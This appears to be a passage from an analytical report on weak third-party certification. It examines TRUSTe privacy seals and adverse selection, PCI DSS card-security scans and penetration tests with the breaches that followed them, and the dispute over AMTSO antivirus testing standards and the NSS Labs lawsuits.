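A site with TRUSTe's seal was thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of web address. He also considered whether TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, which could fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the gap was still statistically significant, but the estimated effect was about a third smaller than the estimate for all sites with similar controls. Part of the overall difference therefore reflects the kinds of sites whose owners seek a privacy seal.

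BBBOnline charged about as much as TRUSTe, up to $7,000 a year against $7,999, but checked applicants more closely. A site had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory complaint-handling record and meet about three dozen privacy rules, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-reports. BBBOnline's better result rests on very few sites. If its members had been as likely to be bad as other sites, three or fewer bad ones would still have turned up by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence that BBBOnline avoided TRUSTe's problem is therefore reasonably good, but the evidence that its seal picked out unusually safe sites is weaker.

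BBBOnline, the stricter seal, had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote. It stopped accepting applications in 2007 after companies lost interest, according to World Privacy Forum (2011).

### Why the worst sites gain most from a cheap seal

Economists speak of adverse selection when the people keenest to accept an offer are the ones the other side would least like to attract, as when bad drivers buy the most car insurance. In the 2006 draft of *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman sets out how this can happen with seals. A site buys one if

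*n* × *π* × *p* × *r* > *c*

where *n* is its yearly number of visitors, *π* its profit on a sale, *p* the share of visitors who trust the seal, *r* the amount by which the seal raises their chance of buying, and *c* the seal's yearly cost.

Suppose three shops each have 100,000 visitors, a fifth of whom trust the seal, and the seal costs $1,000. (The numbers are invented.)

1. *A famous, honest shop* makes $10 on a sale. People already trust it, so the seal raises their chance of buying by only 0.1 percentage points. The seal brings in $200, and the shop does not buy it.
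2. *An unknown, honest shop* also makes $10 on a sale, but the seal raises the chance of buying by 2 points. It brings in $4,000, so the shop buys it.
3. *An unknown, dishonest shop* gets the same 2 points, but makes $20 on a sale because it also sells the customer's address. The seal brings in $8,000, so this shop would pay the most for it.

A careful certifier can reverse this order by raising the dishonest shop's cost *c*, since the shop would have to give up its profitable practices or hide them. A certifier that takes applicants at their word adds almost nothing to that cost. Like the Gujarat auditors, it also has little to gain from looking harder because, as Edelman notes in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a rejected applicant brings in no fee. The argument applies to any certificate sold on these terms, including the newer ones for AI agents.

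A seal is useful to visitors only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less if it had the seal.

In that case, visitors should have learned to ignore the seal, and sites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman's explanation is that visitors learn slowly. Suppose they rate a seal from 0 to 1 by the worst site that holds it, and rely on it as long as their rating is at least 0.6. The certifier first sets its standard at 0.9, then lowers it to 0.4. If visitors update their rating each year by giving 80% weight to their old rating and 20% to the current standard, their rating *k* years after the change is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8^*k*, which stays above 0.6 for four years. During that time, the certifier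 can sell seals to sites that visitors would reject if they knew the current standard. New internet users prolong the effect because they haven't yet learned that the standard fell.

Slow learning explains how a weak seal survives, but certified sites end up worse than the rest only if enough good sites stay away. Edelman also looked for a decline over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 certified sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of all 1,554 in January 2006. (The 5.4% figure covers only members among the most popular sites.) But he had no test results from the earlier years and had to assume that sites had not changed. If bad sites from 1999 had since closed or reformed, the early membership would look better than it was.

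### Selection or harm

As with Responsible Care, a worse record among those who joined does not show that joining made them worse. Edelman compared different sites at one time, so he could not tell whether any site's practices got worse after it received the seal.

The seal may even have improved its members. In its reply, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both this claim and the study's result could be true, since members could improve and still be worse than sites without the seal. TRUSTe did not publish the changes, so outsiders could not judge how much they mattered.

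TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. SiteAdvisor did measure something different, because a site can send hundreds of emails a week without breaking its own privacy policy. The study therefore doesn't show how many members broke their promises. It comes closer to measuring whether sites were safe to use, which is probably what most visitors took the logo to mean.

TRUSTe answered that two of the sites Edelman had named had left the programme and that a third, Funwebproducts, had appeared on its member list because of a database error. Edelman replied that six sister sites were apparently on the list too. Even if all seven were among his 50 bad sites, removing them would leave 43 bad sites out of 917, or 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate among uncertified sites.

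Adverse selection can hurt visitors even if no site changes its behavior, because the seal leads them to sites they would otherwise have avoided. Edelman had no data on how many people the seal misled, but TRUSTe advertised that a property site had credited the seal with an increase in registrations.

TRUSTe took complaints about its members through a service called Watchdog. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and according to TRUSTe's published reports, none had led it to require a member to change anything. TRUSTe disputed this account of its enforcement, saying it had publicly terminated Gratis Internet's membership before New York's attorney general sued the company for selling 7.2 million users' details. But in 2004 TRUSTe had investigated Gratis after user complaints and cleared it.

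### The missed yearly checks

TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008. In November 2014 the FTC announced that TRUSTe had agreed to settle charges of deceiving consumers. The FTC's *Complaint* (2015) alleges that TRUSTe promised to recertify every member annually but did not do so in over 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The annual reviews were supposed to catch new uses of personal data, changes of owner and changes of business model, such as a move to advertising, any of which could make an acceptable site unacceptable. The FTC also charged that TRUSTe had recertified sites whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit.

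TRUSTe (2014) replied that the missed reviews all concerned clients with multi-year agreements, were less than 10% of those due in the period, and resulted from a process it had since fixed. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, added in a blog post that over 90% of these clients had two-year contracts, so TRUSTe had reviewed most of them every other year (quoted in Privacy Laws & Business, *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC*, 2014). If so, the lapse was smaller than the figure of 1,000 suggests, but the seal looked the same whether or not a site had had its yearly review.

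Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2015), TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The payment was disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains), not a fine. Consumer groups called the sum far too low to deter anyone, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC replied that the payment was a significant portion of the fees TRUSTe had received for the reviews it skipped.

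The order, which runs until at least 2035, forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent how, or how often, it reviews its members. TRUSTe also had to give the FTC extra information about its seal for children's websites for ten years. The order did not require stricter privacy rules for the sites themselves, so TRUSTe could comply by describing a lenient seal accurately. TRUSTe soon reached a settlement with New York's attorney general over the children's seal, and the Center for Digital Democracy's *CDD and CCFC Ask FTC to Suspend TRUSTe COPPA role* argued that the facts behind the settlement strongly suggested TRUSTe had already broken the 2015 order.

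## Card-payment security: required scans and penetration tests

TRUSTe decided for itself how closely to inspect a website. The firms that certify shops to take card payments have less freedom, because an industry body writes the rules they apply, examines them before they start work and can remove them from its list. Shops can also lose the right to take cards, not just a logo. But they still choose and pay the firms that certify them.

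### Who writes the rules and who pays the tester

The first Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), dated December 2004, carried Visa's copyright. In September 2006 Visa joined American Express, Discover, JCB and MasterCard in founding the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard. Until then each brand had set its own rules, and retailers had complained about the duplication. The standard has twelve headings, including firewalls, encryption and passwords, and by 2009 these covered more than 225 requirements.

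The Council publishes the standard, but the card brands enforce it through the banks, and each merchant's bank asks for proof that the merchant complies. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes how a merchant gets that proof. It fills in a questionnaire about its own security and hires an approved scanning vendor, whose software probes the merchant's systems over the internet every three months. A merchant with more than six million card transactions a year must also hire a Qualified Security Assessor to examine its systems on site and interview staff. Most merchants have fewer than a million transactions and need no such audit.

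The Council also collects fees from firms it approves. A scanning vendor pays to apply and must then find flaws on a test site under the Council's supervision. Assessors' employees take the Council's training and exams every year. In April 2019 the Council's list had 97 scanning vendors, so a shop that disliked one vendor's findings could try another.

*Security Experts* (Vaas, 2007) quoted Jeremiah Grossman, founder of the approved vendor WhiteHat Security, as saying that the system "seems to be set up not to find vulnerabilities". Grossman told eWEEK that some WhiteHat customers had disputed the severity of their flaws because they needed to pass, and that WhiteHat had sent them to a vendor it thought would pass them. He was criticising his competitors, but his own firm had given up business by sending these customers elsewhere.

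More than 500 organisations, including shops, banks and technology companies, could comment on drafts of the standard in 2009. They also elected two thirds of a 21-seat advisory board. But Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft-shop chain Michaels, testified at a March 2009 hearing that the card companies and banks kept all the power (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, 2010).

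Two of the retailers' complaints fit that suspicion, because both involved changes that would have meant work for the banks. Jones said that Michaels had spent three years asking its bank to accept encrypted card numbers, and that the bank would take them only unencrypted. The National Retail Federation said that it had proposed in 2007 that shops keep an authorisation code instead of the card number, which would leave thieves nothing useful to steal, and that the card industry had dismissed the idea.

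The Council answered that more than 350 organisations had commented in 2007 and that none had asked for encryption all the way to the bank. Michaels had never joined the consultation. Merchants had told the Council that encryption inside their own networks would be too expensive. Leaving encryption out saved money for many merchants as well as banks, so the omission is weak evidence that the card brands shaped the standard to serve their own interests.

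### What the penetration test had to cover

The standard requires both scans and penetration tests. A scan lists weaknesses, while a penetration tester tries to use them to break into the system. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004) had a heading on regular testing and pointed programmers to the OWASP Top 10, a published list of common web flaws. By 2008, requirement 11.3 called for a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change to the system.

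*Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing* (2008), a four-page supplement from the PCI Security Standards Council, left many decisions to the merchant. The merchant's own staff could do the test if they were experienced and did not manage the system being tested. The Council recommended that testers record their methods and results but did not require them to send it the report. It declined to define a "significant" change because that depended on the system. Testers could choose how much to learn about the system beforehand, and they were asked only to "consider" techniques such as tricking employees or attacking wireless connections. If a tester got in, the merchant was supposed to fix the vulnerability and repeat the test until no tester could get in.

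Merchants could also narrow the scope of the test. It covered the systems that held card data and everything connected to them, so a merchant that isolated those systems from the rest of its network could limit the test to them. This was sensible if the isolation worked, and the 2008 text left that check to the compliance assessment.

Version 3.0 of the standard, published in November 2013, expanded the requirement. According to SecurityMetrics' *New Penetration Testing Requirements Explained*, a guide from a testing company, the earlier guidance had left much room for interpreting what a penetration test was. KirkpatrickPrice's *Segmentation and Penetration Testing* lists the expanded requirements. Testers must use an industry-accepted method and test critical systems and the whole perimeter around the card data, from inside and outside the network. They must also check that any separation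 between networks works. Application tests must check for a minimum set of vulnerabilities.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written by a group of the Council's members, added about 40 pages of advice on testers' qualifications, methods and reports but did not change the requirements. The current standard has moved the penetration-testing rule to requirement 11.4 but still requires a test at least once a year, as IT Governance's *Why is a PCI compliance penetration test needed?* explains. Testers still choose among accepted methods and decide how much effort to make, so a skilled tester who spends three weeks on a system and a weak one who spends two days could both meet every requirement.

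Yvette Clarke, who chaired the 2009 hearing, asked why the standard didn't require penetration tests every quarter. The Council replied, in part, that quarterly scans already looked for the same threats, an argument that depends on how well the scans work.

### A test shop with 35 flaws

Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop from software that real merchants use and planted 35 security flaws in it. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and under the Council's rules a shop must fix 26 of those before a vendor may certify it. The other six concerned stored data, such as keeping customers' card security codes in the database, and no outside scan can detect them.

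The researchers then ordered scans from six vendors, four of them approved by the Council, as any customer would. Each vendor first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers fixed only what that vendor demanded and ordered another scan, to find the fewest repairs that would earn a certificate. All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws.

| Scanner | Price | Approved by the Council | Flaws found, of 29 | Detectable flaws left when certified |
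|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's equipment and produced the same results at a sixth of the price. The cheapest approved scanner left fewer flaws than the most expensive one.

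Even the best scanner left seven flaws that the shop should have had to fix. Two of them allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, in this case the login page. None of the six scanners found either one, although they apparently tested for them, since the shop logged between 24,000 and 147,000 requests from each. Rahaman and colleagues also ran four general-purpose web scanners, of which three found neither flaw and the fourth found only one. Some of the failures therefore reflect the limits of scanning software at the time, and a stricter vendor might have missed the same flaws.

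Other failures are harder to excuse. Four of the six scanners certified the shop even though all six had detected that its database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure. According to the paper's results, five of the six broke the Council's guidelines by passing the shop despite flaws they had found, but according to its abstract, none of the six fully complied.

The strictest vendor also made the researchers change a harmless currency-switching feature that its software had wrongly flagged as SQL injection. A merchant who had to pay a programmer for that change might well look for a less strict vendor the next year.

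The four approved vendors had all passed the Council's own test. But in that test a vendor knows it is being tested and gains by finding flaws, while its paying customers want to pass. The Council told Rahaman and colleagues that it keeps changing its test sites so that vendors can't learn the answers. It also said that it warns or removes vendors based on customer feedback, but merchants have little reason to complain about a vendor that passed them.

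Six vendors are a small sample, and the researchers chose ones that looked reputable and that they could afford. They then checked 1,203 real websites that took card payments, using only the 17 tests that would not disturb a working shop. They found at least one flaw on 94% of the sites, and 86% had a flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. The researchers checked the results for 100 of the sites by hand and found one false alarm.

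The most common of these serious flaws, found on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking whether anyone had tampered with them. Because 520 sites, or 43%, had two or more serious flaws, at least that many would have failed even without counting this one, which some shop owners would call a technicality. The researchers could not see the sites' certificates but assumed that most sites had one, because banks require it. Either the scanners had missed the flaws or the banks were letting shops trade without adequate reports, although some flaws may have appeared since the last scan.

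### Heartland, Target and Hannaford

Heartland Payment Systems, then the sixth-largest card processor in the United States, passed its audit in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed a break-in that had exposed up to 100 million cards. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, told Brenner (2009) that the auditors had failed the company. Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, blamed Heartland, saying in a speech quoted in *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* that it had validated its compliance but had not stayed vigilant.

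Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies but let it keep processing payments under strict conditions, with two years' probation after recertification, as Electronic Payments International reported. Heartland was back on the list on 4 May 2009, according to Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009). It later agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards, as Visa announced in *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement*. Failure in this system thus costs a company far more than TRUSTe's members ever risked, but the large costs come after the theft.

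In April 2008, an assessor judged, from what Heartland showed them, that the company met the requirements at that time. The audit did not guarantee that Heartland would still meet them in the autumn, or that meeting them would prevent theft. The standard allowed card numbers to travel unencrypted over private networks, and Clarke said at the hearing that the thieves had taken data in transit on such a network. A fully compliant processor could have had the same vulnerability. The Council maintained that its other requirements should have stopped the thieves or at least raised an alarm.

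In 2013 the retail chain Target lost 40 million customers' card details while it was marked as compliant. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the loss to insecure practices inside Target's network. A quarterly scan is run from outside the network and can't detect such practices, so it was up to the on-site assessor and the penetration tester to catch them. Target's banks could learn from the compliance label that it had passed, but not how hard anyone had tried to get from one part of the network to another.

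The Council has more trouble explaining the case of the grocery chain Hannaford. According to documents obtained by the House committee, Hannaford learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. It received its certificate the next day, with the intrusion still under way. Either Hannaford met the standard and the standard didn't stop the theft, or the assessor certified a firm that should have failed. The Council's usual explanation is that firms lapse after their assessment, but that fits this case only if Hannaford lapsed between the assessor's checks and the certificate.

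### Could the Council's claim be shown false?

Bob Russo, the Council's general manager, told the hearing that the Council had "never found a breached entity to have been in full compliance" at the time of a breach. He compared an assessment to one frame of a film and said that a firm could fall out of compliance almost as soon as the assessor left.

One breached firm that met every requirement would refute him, but such a firm would be hard to find even if the standard gave no protection at all. Suppose that on any given day a firm has a 99% chance of meeting each of 225 requirements, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting them all is 0.99^225, or about 10%. About nine firms in ten would then be out of compliance, whether or not they had been breached. Real lapses tend to cluster, which would make full compliance more common than this, but the scan of live shops suggests that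 it is rare.

If nine in ten firms have a lapse, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten breached firms would all have one by chance alone. That probability falls below 5% only with 29 or more breached firms. Russo did not say how many breached firms his claim was based on, or how many unbreached firms anyone had searched as thoroughly. The Council also cited a Verizon report that 95% of breached organisations lacked effective network monitoring, again with no figure for unbreached organisations.

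Joseph Majka, Visa's head of fraud control, made the stronger claim that compliance gaps had been major contributors to every breach Visa had reviewed. This is easier to test, because an investigator can trace the thieves' route and see whether it ran through the gap. Majka described SQL injection through a company's public website as one common route, the flaw that all six scanners missed a decade later.

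Outsiders could not check either claim. Clarke asked both organisations to explain how Heartland had fallen short. The Council repeated its comparison with a film, and Visa cited a confidentiality agreement and suggested that she ask Heartland. The finding that a breached firm had not complied comes from the card brands, which founded the Council and would have to answer for the standard if a compliant firm were breached. A fair test would give independent investigators a mix of breached and unbreached firms, without telling them which was which, and compare the lapses they found in each group.

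### What the standard improved

The clearest improvement was in what shops stored. Many used to keep the full contents of the magnetic stripe, which a thief can use to make a counterfeit card. The standard forbade this, and a break-in does less damage at a shop that has deleted the data, however the thief gets in. Majka said that investigators no longer came across breached firms holding three to five years of such data. Visa had offered $20 million in incentive payments, backed by the threat of fines, to get large merchants to comply.

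Some of the standard's critics agreed that security had improved. Jones, who called the rules confusing and one-sided, told the hearing that card data was safer than before the standard, though he thought it would probably have become safer anyway. Rich (2009) replied to Carr's interview in *An Open Letter to Robert Carr, CEO of Heartland Payment Systems*. He called the system of standards and audits an unreliable way to prevent breaches, but wrote that it was improving security in the industry.

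The Council kept no statistics on breaches. It pointed to historically low rates of card fraud, but Visa partly credited its own fraud monitoring for them. Nobody ran a trial like the one in Gujarat, which would have meant applying the standard to some shops and not others.

The two halves of the scanner study are a rough substitute because they show which flaws the vendors insisted on having fixed and how often live sites had those flaws.

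| Flaw | Scanners, of six, whose certified test shop no longer had it | Live sites with it |
|---|---|---|
| Default database password | 6 | 0% |
| File directories open to browsing | 6 | 0% |
| Expired encryption certificate | 5 | 1% |
| Outdated remote-access software | 4 | 9% |
| Database open to the internet | 2 | 5% |
| Server details visible | 1 | 21% |
| Outside scripts loaded unchecked | 1 | 63% |
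| Sensitive data sent unencrypted | 0 | 14% |

Flaws that every scanner required shops to fix were almost absent from real shops, and flaws that most scanners passed were generally more common. The match is loose, since 23% of live sites lacked certain protective web-page settings that several scanners required. Shops also have other reasons to fix some of these flaws. Browsers warn customers about expired certificates, for example. But the pattern is what one would expect if shops fix what the scan checks and leave the rest.

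### How the checklist took over

The researchers' test shop and Scanner 4, the approved vendor that charged $495, show checklist drift step by step.

1. The purpose is to keep thieves away from card data. Nobody can observe this directly, because a year without a theft may only mean that no thief tried.
2. The Council breaks the purpose down into more than 225 requirements that a shop can meet and an assessor can mark. Most are sensible, but a risk that is missing from them, such as unencrypted card numbers on a private network, now counts for nothing.
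3. A small shop gets no visit from an assessor, so outsiders check only what a scan can reach. Rahaman and colleagues went through the fullest questionnaire, which has 340 questions, and judged that a scanner could verify the answers to 31. The shop vouches for the other 309 itself, and a false answer seems to carry no direct legal penalty. Six of the test shop's 35 flaws drop out of sight here.
4. The vendor's software looks for the remaining 29 and finds 17.
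5. The vendor demands repairs to only ten. It reports the open database as a minor matter, and the customer has no reason to argue for a harsher verdict.
6. The shop makes the repairs and stops. It now has its certificate, along with 18 flaws that a scan could have found and the six in its stored data.
7. The bank files the certificate. The Council told Rahaman and colleagues that banks and card brands still needed efficient, automated ways to inspect these reports, so there may be nobody at the bank who reads this one closely.
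8. The card brands count certified merchants. Visa told the 2009 hearing that about 90% of large US merchants had validated their compliance, a figure that could reach 100% without anyone repairing the flaws left at step 6.

Penetration tests could interrupt this sequence at the third step, because a person trying to break in can go beyond the list. The standard requires a yearly test that covers a minimum set of vulnerabilities. A merchant that wants only the certificate can hire a tester who does the minimum, or use its own staff.

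## Antivirus testing: AMTSO and the NSS Labs lawsuit

Merchants choose the firms that scan their shops but do not write the rules for the scan. Antivirus vendors come closer to doing both, because they form the majority of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which publishes rules for the laboratories that test their products. In 2018 one of those laboratories, NSS Labs, sued AMTSO and three of its vendor members, alleging that they had used the rules to boycott it.

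### Who belongs to AMTSO

Few companies can test antivirus software before they buy it. In Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Files Antitrust Suit Against Symantec, CrowdStrike, ESET, AMTSO*, the analyst Jon Oltsik says that customers don't know how to test the newer products and that nobody trusts vendors to test their own. Laboratories therefore run malware (malicious software) against competing products and publish scores. These depend on which samples and settings the lab chooses and whether it lets the products update first. Testers need no certificate to operate, as SecurityWeek's *Simmering Tensions in the Antivirus World Erupt Again* points out, so labs with poor methods can publish scores too.

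AMTSO dates from 2008. Its members pay annual fees and include vendors, test labs, academics and reviewers. It had 51 members in September 2018, with about three times as many vendors as testers, according to National Law Review. In its early principles, AMTSO told labs to check that their samples were malicious and to be open about their tests, eWeek reported.

Newer vendors, whose products relied on machine learning instead of lists of known malware, complained that AMTSO's approach could not compare their products with older products. Some ran their own tests. Then VirusTotal, which runs a shared malware database, proposed restricting access for vendors and testers that did not join AMTSO. Many of the newer firms joined and in return could help write the next set of rules.

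AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2018) lists the 18 people who worked on it, and more of them came from security vendors than from test labs. Ten came from nine vendors, including Symantec, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Four, including AMTSO's chairman, Simon Edwards, came from three test labs, and one of the four worked for NSS. The other four worked for AMTSO or for AppEsteem, the company of AMTSO's president, Dennis Batchelder.

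The members adopted the standard on 22 May 2018. NSS voted against it, and in its lawsuit named AV-Comparatives, AV-Test and SKD Labs as other labs that had spoken out against adoption.

### Notice, plan and comment

The standard covers what labs and vendors must tell each other, not how labs should test. According to a notice on its first page of rules, it does not assure accurate results.

A lab must notify every vendor whose product it may test. At least one notice has to go out between two months and five business days before the test starts (Fridays do not count). Notice helps a vendor supply the right version and tell the lab about any feature that needs switching on. Labs that contact vendors directly must reach them all at about the same time, so that none gets a head start. But notice also lets vendors prepare for the test, whereas the makers of real malware give them no such warning.

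The notice comes with a test plan that describes the kinds of threat the lab will use, the settings, the scoring, how the lab collects samples and how a vendor can dispute a result. Publishing the plan makes it harder for a lab to change its scoring after seeing which vendors are losing, and buyers can check whether the test covers what they worry about. Vendors can also use the plan to decide where to put their effort.

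Suppose a product stops 80% of every kind of attack, and a lab announces in its test plan that it will test malicious email attachments, which make up a tenth of the attacks the product's users face. (The numbers are invented.) The vendor's engineers spend a month on attachments and raise the share the product stops to 98%. The lab then accurately reports a score of 98%, but the product's protection against all attacks has risen only from 80% to 81.8%.

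AMTSO recognized part of this problem. It told labs not to reveal so much about their samples that vendors could unfairly influence the results, and it banned vendors from altering a product to affect a test. But the ban applies only during a test and exempts general improvements meant for customers, so the month of work on attachments would be allowed.

Vendors can also comment on the plan before the test. AMTSO's website, quoted by the trade publication SearchSecurity, described this as a chance to highlight "any potential issues with the test design". A vendor knows its own product and may notice that the planned settings would disable much of it, but it may also object to an attack because the product fails to stop it. The lab can ignore the objection, but it has a commercial reason not to if it also sells private tests to vendors.

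After the test, vendors that accept the standard's duties as "participants" can check how the lab configured their product and publish comments beside the results. The test plan must include instructions for disputing a score. Disputes probably push scores upwards, because a vendor has good reason to challenge attacks wrongly marked as missed but no reason to point out those wrongly marked as stopped.

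In exchange, participants must disclose any feature they know prevents accurate testing, any important difference between the tested copy and the one customers get, and any conflict of interest. Labs may not charge extra for this status, and they must publish how they funded the test and what other services they sell to vendors. Similar disclosures would have helped anyone reading a TRUSTe seal or a card-security certificate.

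AMTSO itself decides whether a test complied with its standard. In an early check of a test series by AV-Comparatives, AMTSO (2018) first confirmed that contact details were current, that vendors had received notice and that the test plan was available. Mark Kennedy of Symantec, one of the drafters, said in AMTSO's announcement that the standard "doesn't require that a test has value" but gives customers the information to judge for themselves.

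An easy test can therefore comply with the standard as fully as a hard one. Virus Bulletin (2024) designed its VB100 test to meet the standard, but the test checks only whether one layer of a product can detect common, file-based Windows threats without too many false alarms. Certifying this is reasonable, provided buyers don't take "compliant" to mean "demanding". Labs still write test plans to the standard, now in version 1.3. AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) is one example.

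### CrowdStrike's suit and its licence terms

NSS Labs, of Austin, Texas, sold reports on its public tests, which compared rival products and rated each "Recommended", "Neutral" or "Caution". It also ran private tests for vendors under confidentiality agreements.

In April 2016, NSS Labs agreed to test CrowdStrike's Falcon privately. CrowdStrike considered the results inaccurate, and NSS did more testing. While they were discussing a third round, NSS said it would also include Falcon in a public test. CrowdStrike declined to take part, and NSS got access to the software through one of CrowdStrike's customers, Constellation.

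On 10 February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS Labs from publishing its test results. NSS was due to present them four days later at the RSA Conference, a large security trade show.

CrowdStrike relied partly on its standard terms, which barred customers from letting third parties use Falcon and from conducting "any competitive analysis" of it. Such terms let a vendor block independent tests, because a lab that becomes a customer breaches the contract by publishing a comparison, and a customer breaches it by lending the lab a copy. CrowdStrike argued that it was protecting trade secrets, including its methods of detecting threats.

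The US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block publication. In the court's *Memorandum*, the judge found no trade secrets in the report and no sign that NSS had drawn on the private tests. Any breach of contract by Constellation had already happened, and an order against NSS would not undo it. The judge also thought that NSS's business would be at risk if any vendor that disliked a result could stop its release, while CrowdStrike could publicly dispute a wrong result.

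The judge cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in form contracts that stop people from assessing a product's performance, but only as evidence that the public has an interest in such assessments. The judge did not rule on whether the Act voided CrowdStrike's clause, so other vendors could keep using similar terms.

NSS published its report, which gave Falcon a "Caution" rating. CrowdStrike continued its lawsuit, and NSS's chief executive, Vikram Phatak, told CyberScoop that the suit limited what NSS could say in reply. As a result, the public debate that the judge had counted on was somewhat one-sided.

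### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* summarises the allegations. NSS alleged that CrowdStrike's chief technology officer gathered vendors in San Francisco in February 2017, the month of the Delaware case. They allegedly agreed there that AMTSO would adopt a standard and that they would refuse to deal with any tester that did not follow it. NSS also alleged that they had agreed to put terms in their licences to prevent comparative tests.

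NSS's most specific allegation was that Mark Kennedy emailed AMTSO's members three days before the standard's adoption to say that Symantec would not deal with a testing company that did not follow it. Other vendors allegedly said the same at a meeting two days later. CyberScoop's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors* also reported a claim that vendors had threatened not to do business with testers that voted against the standard.

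NSS kept testing without giving vendors advance details, and said that this lost it money because customers paid less for reports that left out some of the products on the market. If that is right, a vendor can hurt a lab by withholding its product, however well the product would have scored.

AMTSO denied all the allegations and pointed out that the standard was voluntary and that an NSS employee had helped draft it. CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-to-play testing organization" that obtained products by fraud. Tony Anscombe, ESET's security evangelist, had written in April 2018 that NSS's 2017 results contained numerous errors and that NSS had not fixed them all, despite promising to. Batchelder argued that the standard would stop labs from selling undisclosed advantages to vendors that paid more.

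The allegations about Kennedy are consistent with a boycott, but also with vendors acting independently. A vendor that had seen a lab misconfigure its product might well decide to pay only for tests in which it could check the settings, and several vendors might reach that decision separately. To win, NSS had to show that the vendors had agreed with one another. Symantec's public position was also milder than the alleged email. Kennedy said in AMTSO's announcement that Symantec would support the standard in tests "that we commission", which does not cover tests commissioned by others.

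In May 2019, with the case still in its early stages, NSS settled with CrowdStrike. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* quotes the statement NSS issued as part of the deal. NSS said its 2017 test of Falcon had been incomplete and the product "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". It apologised for publishing inaccurate results. The Delaware judge had described the data as "likely true", evidently overestimating their accuracy.

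The other terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far NSS was conceding the facts and how far it simply wanted to end two years of litigation. Still, it admitted to a specific and serious mistake of the kind that a vendor's check of the settings is supposed to catch.

### Balance of interests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, so the plaintiff need not prove that they harmed competition. Courts judge the rest under the "rule of reason", by examining the market and how the agreement affected it. A rule-of-reason claim is much harder for a plaintiff, so NSS pleaded both.

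Standards bodies are exposed to antitrust claims because they bring competitors together to make agreements. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 protects them from *per se* treatment while they develop standards. To qualify, a body must write voluntary standards through procedures that provide for openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. AMTSO said it met every condition.

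The US Department of Justice, which was not a party to the case, asked the court not to accept AMTSO's claim on its word alone. The department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) focuses on balance of interests. When Congress passed the Act, it explained that no "single group of interested persons" should dominate the work. Later government guidance called for meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating the decisions.

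The department considered balance especially important because the other conditions depend on it. Members who all want the same thing have little to debate or appeal, and a consensus rule doesn't protect a minority if one group has enough votes to satisfy it. The department's example was a rule requiring 70% of the votes. If AMTSO's vendors outnumber its testers three to one and only those two groups vote, the vendors hold 75% and could meet that threshold even if every tester voted against them.

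AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers. The department did not argue that this alone disqualified AMTSO, but it thought AMTSO should have to prove that its procedures prevented domination, because AMTSO knew them best. The definition does not require equal numbers, and a body with a vendor majority could presumably satisfy it if, for example, adopting a rule also required the approval of most testers. Vendors also did not always vote together, since ESET had opposed the standard.

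AMTSO's lawyers at Schwabe replied that this reading would "eviscerate" the Act. Standards bodies tend to be small non-profits with volunteer directors, and if they can claim the protection only at trial, they will already have paid to defend the lawsuit. The lawyers have a point about cost, but if a body could qualify merely by declaring itself balanced, competitors could get the same protection by calling their agreement a standard.

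### Dismissal and withdrawal

On 13 August 2019 Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the case without deciding whether the Act covered AMTSO. She noted that this question might involve factual issues, partly because AMTSO's standard dealt with the exchange of information and did not prescribe a testing method.

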